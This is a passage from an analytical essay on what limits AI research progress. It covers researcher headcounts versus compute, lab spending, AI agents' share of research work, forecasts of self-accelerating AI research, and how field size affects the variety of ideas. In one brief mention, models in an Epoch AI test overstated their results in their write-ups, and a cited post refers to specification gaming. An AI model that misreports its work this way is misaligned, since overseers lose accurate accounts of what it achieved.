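| Epoch AI | 10 times (2 to 50) | 2.1 |
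| MIRI, cheapest models | 16 to 60 times | 2.5 to 3.7 |

The estimates differ so much partly because labs often keep their training compute secret and few benchmarks stay useful for long. Gundlach and colleagues' result raises the most doubt about how much extra researchers contribute. If most of the gain came from using a few good ideas on ever bigger machines, the researchers who joined later deserve less credit for it than the growth rates suggest. However, Gundlach and colleagues experimented on small models and extrapolated a long way to the frontier. They also left out improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks may explain most of the progress.

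Tadepalli estimates the return for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The width of the interval reflects how little is known, and even this interval depends on an equation that may be wrong. Dividing growth rates also gave a badly misleading result for Stockfish. Research effort may also have stopped growing steadily. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return is lower than the table's estimate, unless efficiency has sped up too.

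### What a headcount hides

The standard model measures research effort by the number of researchers, which treats them as interchangeable. It implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli reasonably calls this implausible. If a few exceptional people produce most of the important ideas, progress depends on whether funders attract or keep those people, and the total number of researchers funded is a poor guide to it.

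Douglas and Verstyuk defend their use of headcount by noting that pay in their chosen occupations has stayed a constant proportion above the average wage since 1970. This suggests that these workers' average skill has not changed much relative to that of other workers. But individuals can differ hugely in skill even when the average is stable. Erdil and colleagues also warn that the next person hired may be less productive than the average person already there, in which case doubling the headcount would not double the talent.

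A headcount also leaves out where new researchers come from. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, so frontier labs that double or triple their staff every year are mostly hiring people who would otherwise have worked in other sciences or on different approaches to AI. Suppose that 1,000 researchers work on language models and 1,000 on all other approaches, and that 500 of the second group join the first. If λ is 0.75, research on language models speeds up by 36% and research on the other approaches slows down by 41%. Counting only language model researchers would suggest that the field had grown by half, even though the total number of AI researchers had not changed.

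## Which is scarcer, researchers or computing power?

Frontier labs are short of both researchers and computing power, and nobody has yet convincingly measured how far one can replace the other. In 2022, AI researchers elsewhere more often lacked skilled colleagues or data than computing power. How a funder should divide money between hiring researchers and buying chips depends on how much a new researcher can do without new chips.

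### Substitutes and complements

A restaurant can get its dishes washed by hiring more staff or buying a machine, so dishwashing staff and machines are substitutes. Cooks and stoves are complements, because a fifth cook adds little to a kitchen with four busy stoves.

Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Suppose wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and a lab wants the same research as before at the lowest cost. Then σ is the percentage by which it increases its compute per worker. People and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. A common formula for combining them is

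research effort = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

K is the lab's research compute and L is its number of researchers, both as multiples of what it has today. Each has a weight of one half, so the two matter equally at the start. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. The table shows the effect of increasing the number of researchers tenfold while compute stays the same.

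| σ | Research effort compared with today |
|---|---|
| 2.6 | 4.6 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times |
| Almost 0 | Almost no change |

If σ is 0.5, adding researchers without limit could at most double the lab's research effort, because they would spend their time waiting for chips.

### Two opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. If labs respond to cheaper chips by using far more compute per worker, they presumably find it easy to replace one with the other. So Whitfill and Wu fitted the equation

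ln(research compute per worker) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute),

with a separate constant for each company. The result was a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. It implies that when compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, labs use about 380 times as much of it per worker.

However, researchers may learn little about an AI model built in 2024 from an experiment that was large in 2016. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second model, which instead counts the near-frontier experiments a lab can run. This number is the lab's research compute divided by its training compute, multiplied by a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. A lab with equal amounts of both can run one full-size experiment, or a thousand if experiments a thousandth of the size are good enough. This "experiments model" gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error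 of 0.18. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The models give different results because one uses the price of a unit of compute and the other uses the price of a full-size experiment. Labs spent a growing share of their money on compute rather than wages. A unit of compute was becoming much cheaper relative to wages, so in the first model labs seemed to be substituting compute for workers. But frontier AI models grew so quickly that a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages. In the second model, labs were therefore spending more on something they could not do without.

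Both estimates are uncertain. If compute prices are calculated another way, the first model's σ falls to 0.89, just low enough to make researchers and compute complements. Whitfill and Wu also had to use headcounts that include salespeople and managers, and they pieced together many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

The weakest point in Whitfill and Wu's analysis is that they did not know how much compute the labs used for research. They took a ratio from a press report, which said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. If the true ratio was different but constant, their estimates of σ would not change. If it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the experiments model could be badly wrong. Their assumption implies that every lab could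 run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, so that model estimates the effect of a quantity that never varies in their data. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the model accounts for 98% of the variation.

In a later paper with Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu call these findings inconclusive. They propose that labs randomly vary how much labour and compute each research team gets. That would be expensive, so a cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling both helped a great deal but doubling either one alone hardly helped, researchers and compute would be strong complements.

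### How labs divide their budgets

The ratio of one to three between research and training compute looks doubtful even for 2024. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's figures for investors showed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but the company was spreading the research cost over "multiple years". Assuming two years, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI actually spent $2 billion on research compute. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates research from training, so Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion for research and development. It estimated that only about $500 million, or 10%, paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, unreleased models and other research. Whitfill and Wu's measure of training compute also covers released models, so Epoch AI's figures put the 2024 ratio closer to nine to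 one.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses share prospectuses to estimate that final runs also took a minority of research and development compute spending at two Chinese companies much smaller than OpenAI: 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. Chips tend to stand idle more during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed than of the spending.

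Anthropic also spends most of its compute budget on making models rather than running them for customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use made up at least 66% of the company's compute bill in the first half of 2026.

Salaries cost less than compute but still make up about a third of the cost of developing a frontier model, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that compute and infrastructure took 58% of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025, which left 42% for everything else, including pay. These shares don't show which input is scarcer, because a lab that manages its money well shifts it between people and chips until the last dollar spent on each is equally useful, whatever the final split.

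### Ideas that pay off only at large scale

Whether labs need near-frontier experiments depends on how much researchers can learn from small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives some reason to doubt that small experiments are enough. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design for language. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimated that the switch to an early form of transformer had made training 352 times more efficient. A better rule for balancing model size against data made it another 3.7 times more efficient, also mainly at large scale. Together these two changes account for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

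Most of the other inventions they tested improved efficiency less than twofold, and by about the same factor at every scale. Someone training models with only 10¹⁶ operations might therefore have seen a 20-fold gain from better algorithms over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's Law implies for hardware. A group with few chips thus benefits less from the best ideas and has more trouble recognizing them. Some ideas may even make small models worse but large ones better, and a small group would probably discard them.

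Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage using models with fewer than 30 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They trained several sizes of each design and compared how quickly performance improved with compute. Researchers could test a new idea in the same way. But Gundlach and colleagues already knew which design had won, and small errors in the measured rates of improvement would considerably change their figure of 352. Careful small experiments can probably replace some large ones, but a lab would be unwise to commit to a billion-dollar training run based on them alone.

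### What slower growth in compute would do

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* makes the stronger assumption that only compute limits research. An AI model's "time horizon" is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker forecast it from training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and assume that efficiency improves only through experimental compute. Time horizons and compute had both grown at steady rates since about 2019, so under these assumptions, halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of time horizons.

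They then added researchers, giving them a weight of two thirds in research and letting OpenAI's staff keep growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute now slowed the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding researchers changes the result so little partly because compute is needed for training as well as experiments, and partly because compute has grown much faster than staff. This version also sets σ at 1. If people and experiments are strong complements, the extra staff would help even less.

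OpenAI's spending forecasts implied that its compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. Whitfill and colleagues predicted that, with this slowdown, AI would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 rather than 2029. Models that complete such tasks 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. These dates are probably too late, because they are based on time horizons doubling every seven months, and the pace has since increased without a matching acceleration in compute. That also casts doubt on the strict link between growth in compute and growth in time horizons.

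Growth in computing power had not begun to slow by 2026. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's study of who uses the world's AI chips. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to a later Epoch AI update. But the world's stock of AI compute only tripled in 2025, so the leading labs cannot keep growing faster than that stock forever. If their growth fell from fourfold to threefold a year, time horizons would grow about 20% more slowly under Whitfill and colleagues' simpler model (1 − ln 3 ÷ ln 4).

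### What researchers said they lacked

The best evidence that people are scarcer comes from a survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports 410 complete responses from American AI researchers contacted in 2022, before ChatGPT. Two thirds of the responses came from academics.

Of the survey's respondents, 90% said specialized knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to the success of the project that had contributed most to their field, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their current budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and only about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents reported dropping projects for lack of data or researchers more often than for lack of compute. Still, 76% had at least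 sometimes revised a project because they had too little compute.

The budget question is better evidence than the question about importance, because respondents had to choose, whereas almost any scientist will agree that a project needs skill. But few respondents were trying to build the most capable model in the world. Those who already used the most compute worried more about getting enough of it and were more likely to put it first in their budgets. The survey therefore doesn't rule out a severe shortage of compute at frontier labs.

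The respondents also expected compute to matter less in the future. 59% strongly agreed that it had driven the past decade's progress, but only 40% strongly agreed that it would drive the next decade's. 53% strongly agreed that better algorithms would. Frontier labs did not act on that view. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later.

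### Why labs pay researchers so much

Since 2025, labs have competed for researchers with very large pay offers. Sam Altman said that Meta was offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received such a bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann confirmed the offers and called them cheap relative to the value at stake. The Chinese commentator 宁 (2026) recounts this dispute in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*.

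Company accounts are more reliable than rumours about individual offers. OpenAI's British subsidiary paid its 110 employees an average of about $3.1 million in 2025, including shares, up from $1.47 million the year before, according to Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026). That average includes sales and marketing staff, so leading researchers presumably earned more. Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido* reports that employees across the whole company received an average of $1.5 million in shares. For a staff of 4,000, that is $6 billion, while OpenAI spent more than $15 billion on compute that year.

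High pay for researchers does not show that they are scarcer than chips, because large compute budgets themselves make a good researcher more valuable. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, so someone who made that compute 1% more productive would have been worth $50 million a year. Pay would therefore rise with compute in both of Whitfill and Wu's models, and it cannot be used to choose between them.

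宁 argues that companies base their offers on what they would lose if a rival hired the person, and that they pay a premium for whichever job is currently the bottleneck. This would explain why so much hiring only moves people between companies. By one count he cites, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, though it presumably learned how other labs work. Anthropic's research staff, by contrast, more than doubled.

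A shortage of compute can also cause a shortage of researchers. A recruiter quoted in *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, estimates that only about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pretraining. Few companies have the ten thousand or more chips needed to learn the job, and one full experiment can cost several million dollars in compute. Universities cannot train many more such people without giving them access to that many chips.

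Researchers often want compute as well as money. Mark Zuckerberg promised "industry-leading levels of compute" when he recruited for Meta's new laboratory. The Chinese-language newspaper 世界新聞網 reports in *這些行業年薪百萬不少見 中國公司更開「高50%」搶人才* that ByteDance's model team tries to beat offers from OpenAI and Anthropic by 50%, but many researchers still prefer American labs, partly for the chance to work on the most advanced models. Chips are hard to get too. Anthropic says in its prospectus that customer demand consistently exceeds its available compute, and Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026.

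### What to buy with the next dollar

A university group with new funding should usually spend it on people or data, unless its researchers already use a lot of compute. A group needs another researcher if its chips stand idle while nobody has time to design experiments, and more chips if its students wait weeks for a turn on the machines. Keeping people may be the harder part, since four leading AI companies have hired more than 80 professors from American universities in recent years, according to a count from The Atlantic cited by 钟 (2026) in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*.

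The group should also choose questions that it can answer at its own scale, such as why a method works or whether its advantage grows across several small models. Trying to match a frontier lab's search for better training methods would be a mistake, because most of that search consists of experiments the group cannot afford. A small company that wants a competent model can skip much of the search by learning from what the leaders have already tried. MiniMax may have done this, since it spends a larger share of its money on final training runs than OpenAI does. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, so Denain and Wu do not consider the evidence strong.

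A frontier lab is less free to choose between hiring researchers and buying chips. If it doubled its researchers without buying more compute, the gain could be large or almost nothing, depending on which of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is more accurate. Until someone runs a better test, the safer policy is to expand both together and favour researchers who can learn a lot from small experiments.

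## Can AI systems make up for a shortage of researchers?

AI systems can already make up for a shortage of people to write code and monitor experiments, but in late 2026 they were still poor substitutes for the people who decide what to investigate. Coding agents are models that work through tasks on a computer by themselves, and a lab can run as many copies as its chips allow. This lets the lab expand its research workforce without hiring, so headcount no longer measures the size of that workforce.

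### What agents do inside OpenAI

Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). By October, each researcher was running 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per day, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days.

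Running time is a poor measure of work, since an agent that repeats a failed command all night adds eight hours to the total. Completed tasks are a better one. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. But success depended heavily on the kind of work:

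| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that serve models | 25% |

These rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. OpenAI warns that the mix of these tasks changed during the year, so some of the improvement may not come from better models. The figures also leave out most of the thinking that precedes a task. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers developed ideas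 in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If six people with agents do as much work as ten without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This gain is large, but much smaller than 5.7 extra workers per person would suggest.

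### Is research as a whole faster?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers the most direct evidence of whether agents speed up research as a whole. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 of its staff. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Improvement was measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, as CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026)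 reports. If that is right, AI alone raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7, matching the figure implied by OpenAI's survey.

The agreement may be a coincidence, because METR's estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other labs' models are included, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. The index measures performance on well-specified tasks, so it leaves out much of what people want from a general system.

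Anthropic staff who used its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. They could believe this while the company's progress only doubled, for a reason that Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, gives in an essay on Anthropic's code output. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, and every project also needs the other half for reading, planning and interpreting results, then even instantaneous coding would let the researcher finish only twice as many projects. Anthropic's engineers were adding about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, so some of the extra code probably went into things that hadn't been worth writing before.

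### Agents against skilled researchers

Internal company data reflect both the abilities of AI agents and those of the people directing them. Controlled tests can separate the two, but each test covers only part of the research process.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) compared public models with skilled people on tasks related to AI research. On tasks with checkable answers, the best models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, and time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The models usually matched or beat the people at coding and optimization, but they did worse on work that required judgment. When asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even for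 that task, METR had chosen the assignment, so the models did not have to decide what was worth studying.

An earlier METR test compared the costs of people and AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) reports METR's estimate that people spent about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models then tried to improve an already highly tuned entry, with up to $10,000 per run. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR calculated that an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement at a budget between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. The agent was the better buy only below that budget. Stronger models have come out since. But the contest fixes the goal in advance and scores every attempt within minutes, and METR (2026)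 cautions that success on such problems may not carry over to the highly tuned algorithms of a frontier lab.

Inventing a method is harder than tuning one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to match a recent human invention they had never seen, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. The test covers a whole project, from idea to result, but only one. The comparison is also harsh, because the human method came from a successful paper and most human attempts to invent a training method fail too.

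In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer them. The papers' own authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. Two papers are a very small sample, and an author who has already found one answer may undervalue a different one. People also supplied the questions, so the test did not cover finding a good question, which may be the hardest part of research.

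Agents therefore do best where a computer can check the answer. Adding more agents will help most with a shortage of engineers, and much less with a shortage of people who can identify promising research questions.

### When would AI research speed itself up?

If AI speeds up AI research, better research produces better AI, which speeds up research again. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would become self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep getting faster even if a lab added no people and no chips. Their answer is that the product of three numbers must exceed 1:

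return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Besides the return to research (efficiency growth divided by effort growth), the product has two new terms, which measure how much a more capable model adds to research effort and how much more capable models become when algorithms become more efficient. Because the terms are multiplied, the loop fails if any of them is close to zero. For example, even a brilliant AI researcher would not start a runaway process if new ideas had become nearly impossible to find.

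Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1. For the last term they use the historical relationship between compute and ECI scores, which gives 6.5. This means that doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2). The remaining term is the one that nobody has measured properly. For the product to exceed 1, it must be greater than

1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15.

Each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so on this view, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

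One cycle of the loop explains the threshold. With a return of 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice the research effort of the one before. A doubling also makes models 4.5 points more capable. If each point raises research effort by about 15%, those 4.5 points roughly double it, which is just enough for the next doubling to take no longer than the last. With smaller gains, the loop slows down unless the lab adds people or chips.

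Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers. Spreading the fourfold gain evenly over those points gives ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9% per point. At that rate, the next doubling of efficiency would take about a third longer than the last, if research time falls in proportion to effort.

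The 9% figure is probably too high for the period it covers, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and working faster on their own tasks does not speed up the whole lab by the same amount. But it is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point was probably rising. In METR's later interviews, staff reported twice as much benefit from Anthropic's newest internal model as they had reported from Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. If those reports are accurate, the gain per point would pass the threshold as long as the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher.

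The threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the threshold drops below 9%, to 7%. If efficiency grows only 2.5-fold, the threshold rises to 18%. Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop was not yet self-sustaining therefore depends on which estimates are used, and nobody can choose among them with much confidence.

A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total compute by 45%, but further improvement can't bring the saving above 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, so coding and mathematics could also advance faster than other abilities.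 A shortage of compute could slow the loop too. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months. But in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it added that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more data came in.

### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, is much more confident that AI will soon take over the research. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. Before that update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The authors' estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

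This contradicts Cunningham and colleagues less than it seems to. They ask whether the loop could keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips. The AI Futures Project forecasts when a certain kind of AI will exist, assuming labs keep buying chips. AI could replace every researcher at Anthropic in 2027 with the loop still below its threshold, in which case progress would still depend on more compute.

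Cunningham and colleagues and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about how much weight to give the latest evidence. Cunningham and colleagues wrote in September and averaged over a period that began when coding agents were new, while the AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up one lab's research. An average from 2025 is a poor guide to 2027 if the recent acceleration continues, but if the acceleration was temporary, the AI Futures Project's forecast is too early.

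Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such forecasts predict much faster progress than the record supports. He compares them with OpenAI's data on the length of task that its agents complete 80% of the time at work. Between June and October, that length grew far more slowly than either the original *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend would predict. Part of the gap could be because researchers give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which holds down the success rate. But real work is messier than a benchmark, and a forecast about replacing researchers has to account for that. The Epoch AI test also gives reason to doubt these forecasts. Models that achieved 15% of one human invention in October 2026 would have to improve very quickly to replace the best inventors by the end of 2027, though models have improved that quickly at other things.

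### More ideas, or more of the same?

Running a thousand copies of one AI model may add much less variety to research than hiring a thousand people, because the copies share the same training while people differ in their education and hunches.

Small experiments on AI agents give some support to this worry. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (2026) describes a contest to train an image classifier quickly, in which every run of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 converged on the same minor change, a slightly shorter training schedule. Claude Fable 5, a newer model, introduced new ideas, so the sameness may be partly a weakness of older models. But when the company Prime Intellect tested Fable 5 and other recent models on a similar task without internet access, no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques behind the best results all resembled ones already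 in the literature.

Unoriginal work can still speed up a field. Volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements, averaging only about 4% each. AI agents that find many such improvements would speed up research considerably without changing its direction.

Evidence from other sciences is about AI as a tool rather than as a researcher. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as other scientists, but the range of topics they covered was nearly 5% smaller. This is a correlation, and AI use may not have caused the narrowing. AI works best where data are plentiful, so it may draw scientists to popular topics, but scientists already working on those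 topics may also be the first to adopt it. Most of the papers also predate today's AI agents.

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses a simulation to work out when shared AI advice would hurt a scientific community. Each simulated team's research strategy is a set of yes-or-no decisions, and the value of one decision can depend on several others. A team can copy its most successful neighbour, change a decision within its own specialty, or ask an AI system about the decisions that suit computation.

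Such problems are hard because a team can get stuck. Suppose a team makes two yes-or-no decisions and scores 0.6 for two noes, 1 for two yeses, and 0.2 for one of each. If it starts with two noes and changes one answer at a time, its score will fall after the first change and it will go back. Variety among teams is valuable because the stuck team needs to meet another that started with different answers.

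When the AI system gave every team the same advice, the community benefited only if the problem split into nearly independent parts and the teams used the advice in moderation. Otherwise, the teams settled on similar strategies too early and did worse in the long run. Having the system choose at random among several good recommendations did not reliably fix this, but tailoring the advice to each team's other decisions helped across a wide range of problems.

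Fazelpour and colleagues' simulation cannot show how alike real agents are, and it modelled advisers rather than agents that run experiments themselves. But the result suggests that much depends on how researchers use agents. Someone who asks a model for the best way to improve a language model will probably get the same answer as everybody else, while someone who asks for help building an unusual design will get something closer to tailored advice. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test could do all of a project's engineering, which a five-person cognitive architecture team never had enough people to do. Cheap agents could let such a team test its own ideas much faster, if it could afford the chips.

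## Do larger research fields explore more ideas or fewer?

Larger fields probably explore more ideas in total but fewer per researcher. More people can try more approaches at once, but they also read the same famous papers and apply to the same funders. Most of the evidence comes from sciences other than AI, and much of it relies on citations, which are an imperfect record of ideas.

### How growth concentrates attention

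Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and the 1.8 billion citations among them. They divided the papers into 241 subjects and measured each subject's size by its number of new papers per year.

Citations are more unequally distributed in larger fields. One measure of this is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper gets the same number of citations and close to 1 if a single paper gets them all. In the largest fields it reaches about 0.5, as high as income inequality in the most unequal countries. When electrical engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of the field's citations. At 100,000 papers a year they received 16.7%, while the share of the less-cited half had fallen from 43.7% to just over 20%.

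Chu and Evans also measured how closely the order of the 50 most-cited papers correlated from one year to the next, with 1 meaning no change. They calculated a new paper's chance of becoming canonical, which they define as ever reaching the top 0.1% of its field, even for one year. That chance shrank as more papers came out in the same year. Successful papers in small fields rose slowly as readers came across them in other papers' references, while the few that succeeded in the largest fields did so almost immediately.

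Their last measure is disruption. A paper is disruptive if later researchers tend to cite it without citing the work it built on. If they usually cite both, the paper has developed existing ideas.

| Estimate from the trend across fields | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Year-to-year correlation of the top 50 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to reach the top 0.1% | 9 years | Under a year |
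| Papers that disrupt more than they develop | 49% | 13% |
| Highly disruptive papers | 8.8% | 0.6% |

In the last row, 8.8% of 1,000 papers is 88, and 0.6% of 100,000 is 600. By this measure, the larger field produces about seven times as many highly disruptive papers, but it publishes a hundred times as many papers overall.

Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Overloaded readers and reviewers judge a new paper by its relation to famous ones, so authors have to tie their work to those papers. New ideas also compete for attention, and none holds it long enough to spread. Attention is limited. In October 2026 arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before journals review them, restricted each person to two submissions a month, after monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years. It called the cap a stopgap in response to AI.

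Fields usually get older as they get larger, so age could explain the pattern instead. A young field may try many things until it finds a good foundation, and then grow because of it. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, therefore compared each subject with itself over time and allowed for the calendar year. A tenfold increase in papers then raised the correlation of the top 50 by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. A hundredfold increase would raise it by 0.18, so size probably explains less than half of the 0.49 difference in the table. They also found that individual electrical engineers cited the top papers slightly more often when their field was larger, so a new generation with different habits can't be the whole explanation. They concede that they can't rule out other causes.

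A stable list of famous papers is also compatible with rapid progress. The most-cited paper in molecular biology, which describes a way to measure protein, has been the same every year since 1982, and nobody would call the field stagnant since then. *It's all too much* (Physics Today, 2021) argues that such methods papers don't explain the whole pattern in physics, because the top papers in one leading journal don't describe methods. It also argues that averaging over a field as broad as applied physics is unlikely to have produced the pattern, and it accepts Chu and Evans's conclusions. Still, a paper on lasers can transform laser research without becoming one of the most cited in applied physics, and Chu and Evans had no good way to study such small specialties.

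### Do small teams do more original work?

A large field can consist of small teams, and some researchers think these are better at finding new directions. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, compared teams behind more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. The final version appeared in the journal Nature in 2019 and covered 65 million, according to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019). They used the disruption index that Chu and Evans later adopted:

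D = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

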